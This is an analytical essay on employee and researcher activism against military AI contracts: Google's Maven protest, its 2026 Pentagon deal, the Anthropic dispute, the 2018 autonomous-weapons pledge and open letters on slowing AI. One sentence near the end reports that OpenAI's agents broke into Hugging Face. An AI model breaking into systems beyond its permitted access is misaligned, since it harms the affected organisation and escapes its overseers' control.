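Project Maven was a Pentagon programme that used AI to find and identify objects in drone footage. Google's part in it became public in March 2018, and 3,000 employees signed an open letter against it the next month, as Belfield (2020) reports in *Activism by the AI Community*. The Next Web's *Google's AI researchers told management to refuse classified military work* gives final totals of roughly 4,000 signatures and at least 12 resignations. In June, Google announced that it would not renew the contract, which expired in March 2019.

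Employees objected partly to what Maven might become. According to the Center for Public Integrity's *The Pentagon tries to win hearts and minds in Silicon Valley*, Maven's algorithms did not select targets or order strikes. But a former employee recalled that when colleagues heard about drones and machine learning, they soon thought of targeted killing. Their worry looks more reasonable now. Palantir took over Google's role, and The Decoder's *Google signs AI deal with the Pentagon* reports that the military has since used Maven to select targets in the Iran conflict.

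The protest changed Google's decision and therefore what its engineers worked on, but it had much less effect on the programme itself. More than a dozen large defence firms approached Pentagon officials after Google's announcement, so the main effect on the military was probably a change of supplier. The contract was worth only a few million dollars, which made it cheap for Google to give up.

### Belfield's account of employee power

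Belfield offered two explanations for why AI researchers had influenced their employers. The first is that they formed an "epistemic community", a network of recognised experts who agree on how their subject works, what counts as evidence and what policies they want. AI researchers went to the same few conferences, published on the same websites and had access to senior managers and officials. They also spoke up early, before companies and governments had formed firm views on military AI.

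The other explanation is bargaining power, which depends on how much each side can hurt the other by refusing to agree and how well it can bear its own losses. Google's products need constant maintenance by skilled staff who are hard to replace. Google also depends more on public goodwill than a firm like Palantir, which has a few large clients. Newly trained AI specialists could earn $300,000 to $500,000 a year, a sign that demand for them exceeded supply. Demis Hassabis, then head of Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, said in 2019 that "researchers individually have a lot of power" because there were too few of them.

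Belfield saw two main weaknesses in the employees' position. Few belonged to unions, and many had signed agreements that limited what they could say in public, even after leaving. He also expected universities to train many more specialists, who might not share the older researchers' culture, and he thought people who favoured working with the military might become better organised.

Belfield's own examples suggest that scarce talent was not enough to make a protest succeed. Employees of Microsoft, Amazon and Salesforce, which were hiring in the same job market as Google, also published open letters in 2018, these against working with American immigration agencies. Belfield does not count them among the clear successes.

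It is also unclear how widely AI professionals shared the protesters' views. In 2020, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology surveyed AI professionals in American industry. Most were positive or neutral about working on Pentagon-funded AI projects, and they were more willing if a project had a humanitarian purpose. But Belfield cites a small British survey in which 16% of people working in AI had left a company over products they thought might harm society, compared with 5% of all tech workers.

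### How Google dropped its exclusions

When Google decided to leave Maven, it also published AI principles that listed applications it would not pursue. The Next Web reports that the list included weapons and anything else built mainly to injure people or help others injure them. It also included surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms.

The principles soon led Google to give up a chance at JEDI, a cloud computing contract worth up to $10 billion, more than a thousand times as much as Maven. In Defense One's *Google is Pursuing the Pentagon's Giant Cloud Contract Quietly* (2018), employees said that company leaders had hidden their interest in JEDI from staff. Google withdrew in October 2018 and said the work might conflict with its values, according to the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *Google won't bid on $10 billion Pentagon cloud computing deal* (2018).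 Google might not have won the contract if it had bid.

The list excluded certain uses, though, not military customers in general. In December 2022, while the list was still in force, Google won a share of another Pentagon cloud contract, worth $9 billion across four companies.

On 4 February 2025, Google removed the exclusions for weapons and surveillance. Hassabis co-wrote the announcement, which cited "a global competition taking place for AI leadership". Human Rights Watch and Amnesty International condemned the change. Employees had no way to enforce the exclusions, because they were company policy, which Google could change.

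In *Why I left Google DeepMind*, Alex Turner (2026), a research scientist who left that year, reports that Hassabis told staff the principles hadn't changed. Hassabis argued that Google had to work with governments so that democratic values would prevail, and that the company still had to judge that a project's benefits substantially outweighed its harms. Turner objects that a principle is something people commit to in advance so that they can't talk themselves out of it later.

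Turner is right that the new test is easier to pass, but it can still stop a project. In February 2026, Google dropped out of a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice controls for swarms of autonomous drones, although it had advanced in the contest. The Next Web's *Google signed the Pentagon's classified AI deal* reports that the company officially blamed a lack of "resourcing", while records seen by Bloomberg showed that the decision followed an internal ethics review. Google notified the government of its withdrawal on 11 February, before that year's open letters, so the letters can't have caused it.

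A review like this needs a specific project to examine. If Google sells a general-purpose model that the military can use for any lawful purpose, on a network Google can't monitor, its reviewers may never hear of the next drone swarm project.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In January 2026, the Pentagon gave its AI contractors 180 days to accept contracts for "any lawful use", according to Turner. Anthropic already had a contract that ruled out lethal autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. In late February, the Pentagon gave it a few days to drop these limits. Officials argued that a private company should not dictate how the military uses its tools in wartime or while preparing for war.

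After Anthropic refused, the Pentagon declared it a "supply chain risk" and ordered the military and its contractors to stop using its products, and Anthropic sued.

OpenAI signed an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Anthropic's blacklisting. The agreement listed three limits: no mass domestic surveillance, no autonomous weapons and no high-stakes automated decisions. Critics thought the wording left large loopholes. Staff protested, customers boycotted the company and at least one senior employee resigned. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then apologised for a "sloppy and opportunistic" deal and said the company would renegotiate parts of it.

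About 800 people at Google and 100 at OpenAI responded to the dispute by signing an open letter titled "We Will Not Be Divided". They accused the government of trying to make each company fear that the others would give in. They wrote that this strategy "only works if none of us know where the others stand", according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits*.

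This is close to Bicchieri's account of norms, in which people are more willing to act if they expect others to do the same. But the letter could only show employees what other employees thought. The executives negotiating with the Pentagon were the ones who needed to trust one another, and none could be sure that a competitor would hold out.

### Turner's campaign inside Google

Turner tried to change Google's position before it signed. He had concluded that managers would not care if 100 ordinary research engineers resigned, but might listen if a few people who were very hard to replace threatened to leave. He focused on Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist and a leader of its Gemini project, who had signed the 2018 pledge against autonomous weapons.

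About 250 colleagues signed Turner's petition asking Dean to oppose an unrestricted deal. In March, Dean and other AI researchers signed a brief supporting Anthropic's lawsuit. Microsoft also filed a brief, but Google did not.

Turner also wrote a 25-page proposal for contract terms and a review body that would check military deals. Cloud staff would have held two of the body's seven seats, and the body could have delayed a contract by at most ten days. Managers could have overruled it, but would have had to disclose this to AI staff in a yearly report. Turner sent the proposal to Hassabis, who told him to have two senior policy staff evaluate it. According to Turner, they did not do so before the company signed.

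Outside Google, Turner approached the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI at its conference in Paris. When an organiser asked for a show of hands, almost everyone supported a statement backing Anthropic. The leaders had promised to poll the members, but Turner says they never held the poll or issued a statement. If his account is right, the association had the shared culture that Belfield describes but did not act on it. But Turner is a participant with strong views, and some people may have acted in private without telling him.

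### The April letter and the contract

On Monday 27 April 2026, more than 600 Google employees asked chief executive Sundar Pichai to refuse all classified military work. More than 20 of them were directors or vice presidents, according to AFP's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026). They said they had a duty to speak up because "our proximity to this technology creates a responsibility", SiliconANGLE's *Hundreds of Google employees sign letter* (2026) reports.

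Their main argument was that Google can't see what users ask its models to do on classified networks, which have no connection to the public internet or to Google's own systems. The company could ban certain uses in the contract but couldn't tell whether anyone had broken the ban. The signers concluded that Google could avoid contributing to harmful uses only by refusing classified work altogether. This was a demanding request, since it would also have ruled out harmless uses such as summarising secret documents. Even Turner, who signed, thought refusing all classified work was the wrong limit, though better than no limit.

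Google signed the contract at 4 p.m. the same day, according to a person quoted in Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026). Some reports date the deal a day later, probably because Google confirmed it on Tuesday. The letter arrived too late to influence the negotiations. The February letter and Turner's petition are better tests of employee pressure, because Google's managers had about two months to respond to them.

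The contract lets the Pentagon use Google's models for "any lawful government purpose". It also states that the system "is not intended for, and should not be used for" mass surveillance within the United States, or autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told reporters that the "should not be used for" wording has no legal force, because it only indicates that such uses would be unwelcome. Google cannot veto the government's lawful decisions, and must help adjust the models' safety filters if the government asks. OpenAI says it kept full control of its safety systems. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) also described Google's terms as more permissive than OpenAI's, though lawyers could compare only the parts of the contracts that had become public.

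A Google spokesperson called the deal an extension of an existing agreement. The company said it still opposed using AI for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Kent Walker, its president of global affairs, told staff in a memo on Tuesday that Google had "proudly worked with defense departments" (Miller, 2026, *Google Defends Pentagon AI Deal After Employee Protest*). Walker did not directly confirm that the contract existed. A week later, a DeepMind researcher said many colleagues still hadn't heard of it.

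### Why the second protest failed

| | 2018 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What Google supplied | Analysis of drone footage for one programme | General-purpose models for any lawful purpose |
| Signatures on the main letter | About 4,000 | Over 600, rising to about 1,000 in a week |
| Known penalty for refusing | None | Anthropic had lost its military business |
| Result | Google let the contract expire | Google signed |

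Nolan (2026), in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, asked current and former employees why they had lost influence. They pointed first to the job market, where tech companies had laid off many workers and hoped that AI would replace more of them. Threatening to resign had therefore become riskier for the employee and less worrying for the company.

Belfield's account would predict this, but it fits ordinary software engineers better than DeepMind's researchers. Steinhorn (2026) reports in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* that DeepMind has had no layoffs in years and worries about losing staff. Steinhorn is sympathetic to the employees and relies mostly on union supporters as sources. A DeepMind employee quoted in Slashdot's *Google Staff Resign In Backlash Over Its AI Contracts With Military* (2026) was less optimistic, saying that a "pipeline" of early-career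 people could fill the empty posts.

Google had also made it harder to organise. A former employee who resigned over Maven told Nolan that the company later closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network. This may partly explain why the 2026 letter attracted only a quarter as many signatures as the 2018 petition, although the petition had more time to collect them. Turner was still able to criticise unrestricted military contracts in a DeepMind discussion channel, where more than 125 colleagues reacted with a heart. He then contacted them privately about his petition.

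Other companies' willingness to do military work does not fully explain Google's change of position. In 2018, defence firms were eager to take over Maven, and Google left anyway. By the end of April 2026, OpenAI and xAI had accepted similar terms, so Google could argue that its refusal would not keep AI off classified networks. Unlike in 2018, Google now had direct rivals in AI that could use the military's business to get ahead.

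The clearest difference between 2018 and 2026 was government pressure. Nobody is known to have threatened Google for leaving Maven, but in 2026 its managers had just watched the Pentagon punish Anthropic. Turner warned Google's lawyers that if the company left this threat unchallenged, the government could use it against Google in every later negotiation. Companies could still refuse, as Anthropic had, but they risked much harsher consequences than in 2018.

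Suppose, using invented numbers, that each resignation costs Google $2 million in lost work and recruitment. If 12 people resign over a contract that would earn $5 million, their departures would cost $24 million, so Google does better to drop the contract. Now suppose a later contract, and the business it leads to, would earn $500 million, and that refusing it would bring government penalties worth another $1 billion. Google would then keep the contract unless more than 750 such people were ready to leave. Twelve resignations would no longer change its decision, even though each employee is as hard to replace as before.

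Belfield's account is incomplete because he considered how much employees could harm their employer but gave much less attention to how severely a government could punish it. His framework has room for government punishment, since bargaining power also depends on how well a company can absorb the loss from a dispute. But the framework contains so many factors that it could explain almost any outcome afterwards. There were only two protests, with at least four major changes between them, so nobody can tell how much each change contributed.

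Turner's plan was a sensible response to the higher stakes, because losing a few people like Dean might have hurt Google as much as losing hundreds of engineers. He didn't want to rely on a larger group of senior staff because managers could offer some of them, say, $15 million to stay, and the others would then lose confidence that anyone else would leave. Ana faced the same problem with the hiring tool.

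OpenAI's experience suggests that public attention was another difference. Its deal provoked a customer boycott and staff dissent, and the company promised changes. Google's deal came two months later and attracted less attention, even among its own employees. Belfield had argued that companies that sell to the public are vulnerable to bad publicity, but that vulnerability helps protesters only if the public notices the deal.

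### The Pentagon's memory of 2018

The Maven protest still affected Google's relationship with the military eight years later. In March 2026, The New York Times reported (as quoted by Turner) that some Pentagon officials were reluctant to rely on Google because it had dropped a contract in 2018 after staff protests. The brief that Dean and his colleagues signed added to these doubts. A former official said some people in the administration feared that Google might agree to broad use of its AI and then back out again.

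So the employees had some influence over the customer even when they couldn't persuade their own managers. Turner believes he helped make the Pentagon hesitate, since he had recruited Dean and nearly half of DeepMind's 18 signers. The newspaper's report is evidence that officials were worried, but not that their worry delayed the contract by any particular amount of time.

This reputation could also have worked against the protesters, because a company that wants to convince a customer it won't walk away again has a reason to accept looser terms and to tell its staff that it is proud of the work. No direct evidence shows that Google reasoned this way, but it would fit both the contract and Walker's memo.

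### Resignations and the right to criticise

Several employees left over the deal or Google's military work more broadly. When Turner published his essay, he knew of one other person who had resigned over the contract, René Mayrhofer, a director of Android security. In October, the AI researcher Andreas Kirsch resigned because he thought Google's oversight was too weak for military and classified work. Dean also left, in August, but his departure is poor evidence of a protest. *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Dean and several other prominent researchers left during wider trouble at DeepMind, and Turner concedes that no public information links Dean's departure to the Pentagon.

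Sofia Liguori, a research engineer in London, had worked on making electricity grids more efficient. Biddle (2026), in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, reports that she stopped working the day after the April deal became public, using sick leave and holiday, and resigned in October. She had first tried to change the company from within. Breese (2026), in *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza*, reports that a manager refused to let her discuss Google's contract with Israel at a team meeting. Her posts in internal channels disappeared if they contained the word "genocide", and Google said they broke its rules against aggressive language.

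Liguori then spoke to journalists even though her contract forbade her to criticise Google for life. In early November, a Google executive told British staff that the company would not enforce this clause against former employees who criticised it. The timing suggests that the publicity influenced this decision. The concession on speech eases one of the two weaknesses that Belfield identified, but it left the military contracts unchanged.

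### The union campaign at DeepMind

Employees in London are trying to fix the other weakness, the lack of a union. *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* (Nolan, 2026) reported in May that 98% of Communication Workers Union members who voted at DeepMind had backed a bid for recognition. Only union members could vote, so the figure does not show what most staff wanted. The campaigners asked Google to restore its exclusions for weapons and surveillance, create an independent ethics body, and let individuals refuse projects on moral grounds.

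After months of meetings, two unions applied to Britain's Central Arbitration Committee on 12 November for a ballot that would bind the company (Bot Mutiny, *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot*, 2026). Google said it respected employees' right to choose and had acted in good faith. By then, a change in the law had allowed a different union, Prospect, to recruit inside Google's British offices (Stan, *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters*, 2026). The DeepMind ballot, which would cover roughly 1,000 to 1,200 people, had not taken place by the start of December.

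Union recognition might not give staff a say over military contracts. Steinhorn reports that DeepMind's management believes the union could negotiate only over matters such as holiday pay and hours. The union could still organise strikes or publicity, and would make it easier for employees to act together.

A right to refuse projects would also be harder to use than in 2018. An engineer who objected to Maven could ask to work on something else. In 2026, a researcher who makes Gemini better at reasoning improves it for schools, hospitals and the military, and can't tell which will use the improvement. To avoid contributing to military uses, she would have to stop improving Gemini altogether. The campaigners have proposed something like this, a "research strike" in which employees would refuse to work on Google's core AI products.

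## The 2018 pledge against autonomous weapons and its signers

When Turner asked Jeff Dean to oppose Google's deal with the Pentagon, he was counting on a pledge Dean had signed eight years earlier. The Future of Life Institute announced the pledge in July 2018 at an AI conference in Stockholm. It concerned lethal autonomous weapons, which can find and kill a person without a human making the final decision. Signers promised to "neither participate in nor support the development, manufacture, trade, or use" of such weapons.

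Conn (2018), in *AI Companies, Researchers, Engineers, Scientists, Entrepreneurs, and Others Sign Pledge*, counted over 160 organisations and 2,400 individuals among the pledge's first signers. They included Google DeepMind, its co-founder Demis Hassabis, Elon Musk, and the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio. Some had signed earlier letters asking the United Nations to consider new rules, but according to DSIAC's *Elon Musk, Google DeepMind Founders, and Others Sign Pledge* (2018), the pledge was the first time they had individually promised not to develop the weapons. The Future of Life Institute's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Pledge* (2018) has since gathered 5,218 signatures.

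### How a pledge can bind

A pledge like this has no legal force, so it relies on the signer's conscience or other people's reactions. Someone who has publicly promised never to work on autonomous weapons would be embarrassed to explain a new job on a weapons project, and may not apply for one. If she breaks the promise, colleagues may not trust her next one. A pledge with many signers may also make a researcher more willing to refuse a weapons contract, if she knows that the other people who could do the work have refused it too.

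The pledge's mutual assurance was weak from the start because the companies most likely to build the weapons didn't sign. The Outline's *AI developers promise they won't automate murder, with one notable exception* pointed out the absence of Northrop Grumman, Boeing, General Atomics and Textron, which together had 66% of the American military drone market. Most of the signers were scientists and academics, many of whom had probably never thought of building a weapon.

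Conn's announcement defined lethal autonomous weapons to exclude drones under human control and systems that only defend against other weapons, but neither the announcement nor the pledge defined "support". A signer could reasonably wonder whether it covered publishing a method for tracking moving objects, or improving a general-purpose model that an army later buys.

The organisers also did not name anyone to check on signers or set a penalty for breaking the promise. The Outline noted that a company that broke it "would just look bad". The pledge has no end date. Signers wrote that they were holding themselves to this standard because there were no laws against the weapons, so a signer might argue that the promise lapses once such laws exist.

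Vague wording makes reputation a much weaker penalty, because colleagues may disagree about whether a signer has broken the pledge. Suppose a signer's employer takes on military work. Staying in her job is worth 10 to her, and the respect of everyone in her field is worth 20. If 90% of her colleagues agree that staying breaks the pledge, she expects to lose 18, so she does better to leave. If only 30% agree, she expects to lose 6, so she stays. In the tax experiment described earlier, the oath with the best result also named the exact behaviour at issue.

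### The boycott of KAIST

Three months before the pledge, a much smaller group of researchers put pressure on KAIST, a leading South Korean university. KAIST had opened a research centre with the arms company Hanwha Systems in February 2018. The Korea Times' *Hanwha, KAIST to develop AI weapons* (2018) set off the dispute. Hsu's *Boycott Threat Terminated 'Killer Robot' Project* says the newspaper mentioned an AI-based missile, unmanned submarines and armed quadcopters.

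Toby Walsh, an Australian AI professor, and the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots wrote to KAIST's president but apparently got no reply. After two weeks, Walsh proposed a boycott. *AI and Robotics Researchers Boycott South Korea Tech Institute* (Conn, 2018) reproduces the boycott letter and names its 56 signers, including Bengio, Russell and Geoffrey Hinton. The signers said they would not visit KAIST, host its researchers or join its projects until its president assured them that the centre would not develop autonomous weapons "lacking meaningful human control".

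The organisers planned to release the letter on 4 April. KAIST's president, Sung-Chul Shin, answered that day, after a journalist from Times Higher Education had contacted the university. He denied any intention of developing lethal autonomous weapons and promised that KAIST would do no research "counter to human dignity", including research on autonomous weapons without meaningful human control. Walsh said this left "some questions unanswered" (Times Higher Education, *Korean university warned of boycott over 'killer robot' fears*, 2018). He consulted the other signers, and on 9 April they called off the boycott.

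| | KAIST boycott | 2018 pledge |
|---|---|---|
| Who had to act | KAIST's president | Every signer |
| What they had to do | Promise that one centre would not develop certain weapons | Neither take part in nor support such weapons |
| Who judged the result | The 56 researchers | Nobody named |
| Penalty | Loss of visits and joint research | None stated |
| When it ended | When the president gave the assurance | No end date |

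According to Hsu's headline, the boycott threat ended a "killer robot" project, but the centre stayed open. In *Global AI experts boycott KAIST over 'killer robots'*, Park (2018) reported that KAIST would keep working with Hanwha and continue its defence research. Park listed the centre's four main tasks as a command system, navigation for unmanned submarines, aviation training and object tracking. In his reply to the boycott, Shin mentioned logistics, navigation and aviation training, but not object tracking, which is probably the task closest to aiming a weapon.

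KAIST gave the assurance, took the news of the centre's opening off its website and began describing Hanwha Systems as an "IT firm", but it is unclear whether it changed its research. If Shin was right that KAIST had never intended to build autonomous weapons, his promise required no change. He may have answered quickly as much because the promise was easy to make as because of the pressure, since the researchers had asked only for a statement and not for the contract or an inspection. Russell told Hsu that the answer was "the best we could hope for" short of KAIST giving up the contract, and that many signers wanted to keep an eye on its work.

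KAIST has since done more military research. In July 2023, it opened a centre with another Hanwha company to help unmanned military vehicles navigate rough ground and cope with jamming (The Asia Business Daily's *Hanwha Aero Partners with KAIST to Develop Autonomous Driving Technology*). Two years later, it joined a Hanwha Systems agreement to develop AI for air defence that would analyse threats and help commanders choose weapons (The Asia Business Daily's *Hanwha Systems Forms Academia-Industry Partnership for "Sovereign AI" Development*). Neither project necessarily breaks KAIST's promise, because the vehicles can steer themselves without deciding whom to shoot, and commanders can still make the final decision after receiving the AI's advice. None of the 56 researchers appears to have published a check on whether KAIST has kept the promise.

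Crowder (2018) noted that Ronald Arkin, a computer scientist, thought it "a bit extreme" to boycott a whole university over one laboratory. Boycotting only the laboratory would have been fairer to KAIST's other researchers, but it would probably have worried the university's president less.

### What companies and researchers promised in 2019

In 2019, the Dutch advocacy group PAX surveyed 50 technology companies in 12 countries about how they kept their products out of lethal autonomous weapons. Klare (2019) reports in *Few Tech Firms Limit Autonomous Weapons* that PAX rated seven of the companies, including Google, as following best practice, 22 as of medium concern, and 21, including Amazon and Microsoft, as of high concern.

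These ratings describe the companies' policies rather than what they built. PAX also put companies in the worst category if they did relevant military work and refused to answer its questions. Companies may later drop a good policy. Google's high rating presumably rested on its list of excluded uses, and Google removed weapons from that list less than six years later.

*Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, the survey mentioned earlier, also found strong opposition among individual researchers. The 524 respondents were authors from leading conferences, who answered in September and October 2019, and 58% of them strongly opposed other researchers working on lethal autonomous weapons. If their own organisation decided to work on them, 31% said they would resign or threaten to, and 25% said they would speak out publicly. However, only 17% of the researchers contacted took part,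 and threatening to resign is much easier than resigning.

Nothing on that scale happened at Google in 2026. In August, Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026) reported only that "multiple employees" had publicly given the Pentagon contract as their reason for resigning. The comparison is a little unfair to the survey's respondents, because they were asked about weapons, while Google had agreed to supply a general-purpose model and staff could disagree about whether that counted as weapons work.

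### What the signers did in 2026

Turner names five senior people at Google who had signed the pledge: Dean, Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder Shane Legg, and the research leaders Raia Hadsell and Jay Yagnik. His essay is the fullest account of how signers behaved, but he had campaigned against the contract and resigned over it.

Turner reasoned that he did not have to persuade Dean to leave over an unrestricted military contract, because Dean had in effect agreed to leave by signing the pledge and had restated the promise on social media. Turner organised his petition partly to show Dean that colleagues supported him. Turner writes that Dean was the only Google executive to take a public stand, which Dean did by signing the court brief backing Anthropic.

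The two met for lunch on 17 March. Turner suggested that Dean lead a new body to review military contracts, but Dean did not take up the idea. Turner has kept the rest of the conversation private. Google signed the contract in late April. Turner left, and Dean stayed for another three months.

In Transformer, which published a shorter version of the essay, Turner guesses that Dean never threatened to resign, because a threat would have led to at least some binding limits in the contract. The absence of such limits is weak evidence, since Turner also believes the Pentagon would have rejected the limits he proposed. Google may have had to choose between an unrestricted contract and no contract, and it could have chosen the unrestricted one even if Dean had threatened to resign.

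Fortune (2026) reported that Dean left in August to co-found Discovery Loop, which aims to automate research in machine learning, science and engineering. Google is investing in the company, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026). Turner wrote that Dean had now honoured his pledge, whatever his reasons for leaving. If Dean would have left to start the company anyway, he acted as the pledge required, but the pledge didn't change what he did. If "support" includes improving models that the military uses, leaving may not be enough to keep the pledge, because Google could use Discovery Loop's research tools to improve Gemini.

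Hassabis has said more than the others about military work. In February 2025, soon after Google dropped its exclusions, he told Axios, "Our values and our intent has not changed" (*Google's Hassabis explains shift on military use of AI*, 2025). At a staff meeting in January 2026, he said he was comfortable with Google's position, according to a Business Insider report cited by TechSpot. He argued that it made sense to help democratically elected governments with matters such as cybersecurity and biosecurity. He made both statements before the April contract, so we can't tell from them how he reconciles the contract with the pledge.

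Belfield quotes Hassabis as saying in 2019 that the best thing AI researchers could do was "vote with their feet" and avoid companies whose results they disagreed with. Hassabis gave up running DeepMind in August 2026 but stayed as its chairman and became chief scientist of Google's parent company, Alphabet. Legg, Hadsell and Yagnik do not appear to have explained publicly how they interpret the pledge.

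Unlike signers who were employees, Musk did not have to persuade a manager. Fortune (2026) reported that his company xAI accepted a similar contract before Google did. If that contract conflicts with the pledge, Musk can't say that someone else made the decision.

Russell and Bengio had signed both the pledge and the KAIST letter, and neither worked for a company negotiating with the Pentagon. According to Turner, Russell called the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic an "extortion racket" at the Paris conference but did not produce the public statement he had agreed to try to organise. Bengio's office declined to make one. Not making a statement did not break the pledge, which covered only what signers took part in or supported.

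Boycotting KAIST was much easier than boycotting Google would have been. The 56 researchers risked losing some trips and joint papers. Academics who joined a similar boycott of Google could have lost collaborators and research money, and their students could have lost jobs. KAIST also depended on the good opinion of other academics much more than Google or the Pentagon did.

### Did staying break the pledge?

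Turner argues that signers who stayed at Google after April 2026 were supporting autonomous weapons. His argument has four premises:

1. The signers promised not to support the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons.
2. Google has agreed to supply its models to the Pentagon and cannot prevent it from using them for such weapons.
3. The Pentagon wants to use AI in such weapons.
4. People who keep improving a product for a customer support what they know the customer wants to do with it, if they have no way to prevent that use.

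If all four are true, a signer who continued to work on Gemini broke the promise.

The first premise is the text of the pledge. One could object to the second that Google's contract states limits, including one on autonomous weapons without "appropriate human oversight". But Google probably can't enforce that limit, and it is looser than the pledge. Under the definition in Conn's announcement, a weapon is autonomous if no person makes the final decision to kill. A drone that chooses its own victims would meet that definition, but a commander who launches it and can call it back might still count as appropriate oversight.

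For the third premise, Turner cites the Pentagon's 2026 budget request, which he says included more money for autonomous weapons than for the Marines. The request is good evidence that the military wants these weapons, but weaker evidence that it will use Gemini in them, since a large language model seems a poor choice for steering a small drone. Engineers could still use Gemini to write the drone's software or sort through images of possible targets.

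The fourth premise is the main point of disagreement. A defender of the signers can reply that a general-purpose model is not a weapon. The army also uses spreadsheets, and few people would accuse a signer who improved spreadsheet software of supporting autonomous weapons. On a very broad reading of "support", academics who publish their methods would break the pledge too, because weapons makers can read their papers, and the thousands of professors who signed can't have meant that.

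But signers promised not to "support" the weapons as well as not to "participate in" them, so "support" has to cover some indirect help. On a sensible reading, whether help counts would probably depend on how much it matters to the weapon, how likely the use is, and how much say the person has. By that test, a researcher who makes Gemini better at explaining chemistry has a good defence. Hassabis and Musk have a worse one, because they had influence or control over what their companies sold. DeepMind's position is also awkward, because it signed the pledge as an organisation and now develops the model that Google supplies.

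A signer might also argue that she can do more against autonomous weapons by staying at Google. Google's withdrawal from the drone swarm contest after an ethics review gives this some support, since such a review presumably works only if people who care about the issue are there. Turner replies that the April contract was the clearest test Google's AI staff were likely to face, and that the people who stayed won no binding limits. He adds in Transformer that a pledge "binds, even when it is personally costly", so signers who tried and failed to stop the contract would still have to keep their pledge.

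Turner is right that "I can do more good from inside" is a poor excuse for breaking this kind of promise. The pledge contains no exception for good intentions, and almost anyone offered military work could claim one. But signers only need an excuse if staying at Google counts as support, and the pledge is too vague to settle that. Turner's argument therefore doesn't show that every signer at Google broke the promise, though it is fairly strong against those with power over the contract.

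Turner's more modest demand is easier to accept. He thinks a signer had three honest options: explain how staying fits the pledge, admit to no longer holding to it and say why, or leave. A signer can take the first option without agreeing with Turner about what counts as "support". If prominent signers say nothing, other companies and governments have less reason to believe AI researchers' later promises, even those the researchers fully intend to keep.

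### Counting who kept the promise

Nobody appears to have published a systematic count of how many signers kept the pledge. The Future of Life Institute collects signatures but does not report on what signers do afterwards. A researcher could draw a random sample of the 2018 signers and trace their employers, grants, patents and papers, but this would miss secret work.

The share of signers found to have kept the pledge would depend heavily on how "support" is defined. Suppose that 3 out of 300 signers had worked directly on autonomous weapons and another 57 had worked on general-purpose AI for companies that sell it to armed forces. If only direct work counts as support, 99% kept the pledge, but the figure falls to 80% if the general-purpose work counts too.

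Even if 99% of signers had avoided autonomous weapons, it would be hard to judge the pledge's effect without a comparison group. The researcher could trace authors from the same 2018 conference in Stockholm who worked on similar subjects but did not sign. If 98% of them had also avoided autonomous weapons, the pledge could account for at most about one signer in a hundred, and some of that difference might exist because people already inclined to avoid such work were more likely to sign.

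## Open letters asking to slow AI development, 2023 to 2026

The signers of the 2018 pledge made a promise about their own work. People who sign an open letter usually ask somebody else to act, which is easier for them but leaves the result to whoever receives the letter. Four well-known texts published since 2023 deal with slowing or restricting AI.

| Text | Request | Addressed to | Signers |
|---|---|---|---|
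| Pause letter, March 2023 | Stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months | AI laboratories, then governments if the laboratories refused | Researchers such as Bengio and Russell, and Elon Musk |
| Extinction statement, May 2023 | Treat the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority | Nobody in particular | Researchers and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic |
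| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | Prohibit the development of superintelligence until two conditions hold | Nobody in particular | Researchers, politicians and celebrities |
| "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026 | Support an international effort to develop tools for slowing AI | The US government | Employees of AI companies, including Anthropic's chief executive |

The Future of Life Institute organised the first and third texts, and the Center for AI Safety, another non-profit, organised the second. Superintelligence means AI that is far better than people at almost every mental task. The two conditions for lifting the ban were broad scientific agreement that developers could build superintelligence safely and strong public support.

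Heads of the leading companies mostly signed the texts that didn't ask them to stop anything. According to *What open letters have been written about AI safety?*, the main exception was Musk, who signed the March 2023 letter calling for a pause. The extinction statement, published two months later, called for no restrictions and drew much wider support from the industry. It also described the danger in stronger terms, so fear of AI can't explain the difference.

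### The pause that did not happen

The March 2023 letter appeared about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, and more than 30,000 people eventually signed it. No leading laboratory announced a pause, and no government imposed one. Sam Altman said in April that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time, but he was correcting the letter's organisers rather than agreeing to their request. Musk announced his own AI company, xAI, in July, and it released its first model before the end of the year.

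*Why They're Worried* (2023), by the MIT students Isabella Struckman and Sofie Kupiec, reports why early signers of the letter calling for a six-month pause had signed it. Relatively few were mainly worried about extinction. Many doubted that a pause would happen or achieve much, and signed because they disliked how fast companies were competing or wanted more public debate. Only some signers chose to answer, so the proportions may not hold for the rest. Still, the answers show that signing the letter didn't necessarily mean thinking there should be a pause.

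Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, later explained why he had thought a pause made little sense in 2023. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he wrote that nobody had a good answer for what to do with the extra time. He argued that models were too weak to deceive people or act coherently on their own, so studying them to prevent such behaviour would have been like learning human psychology from bacteria. This objection is reasonable for laboratory research but less persuasive for politics, since companies and governments could have used the time to work out how to check whether a rival had stopped training. The signers of the 2026 letter were still asking for tools for checking this.

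### "Pacing the Frontier"

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, 1,134 employees of AI companies published a short statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that companies might soon automate AI research and that models could then improve faster than anyone could understand or control. They asked the American government to back international work on the technology and rules that would let the world "deliberately pace" automated AI development, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

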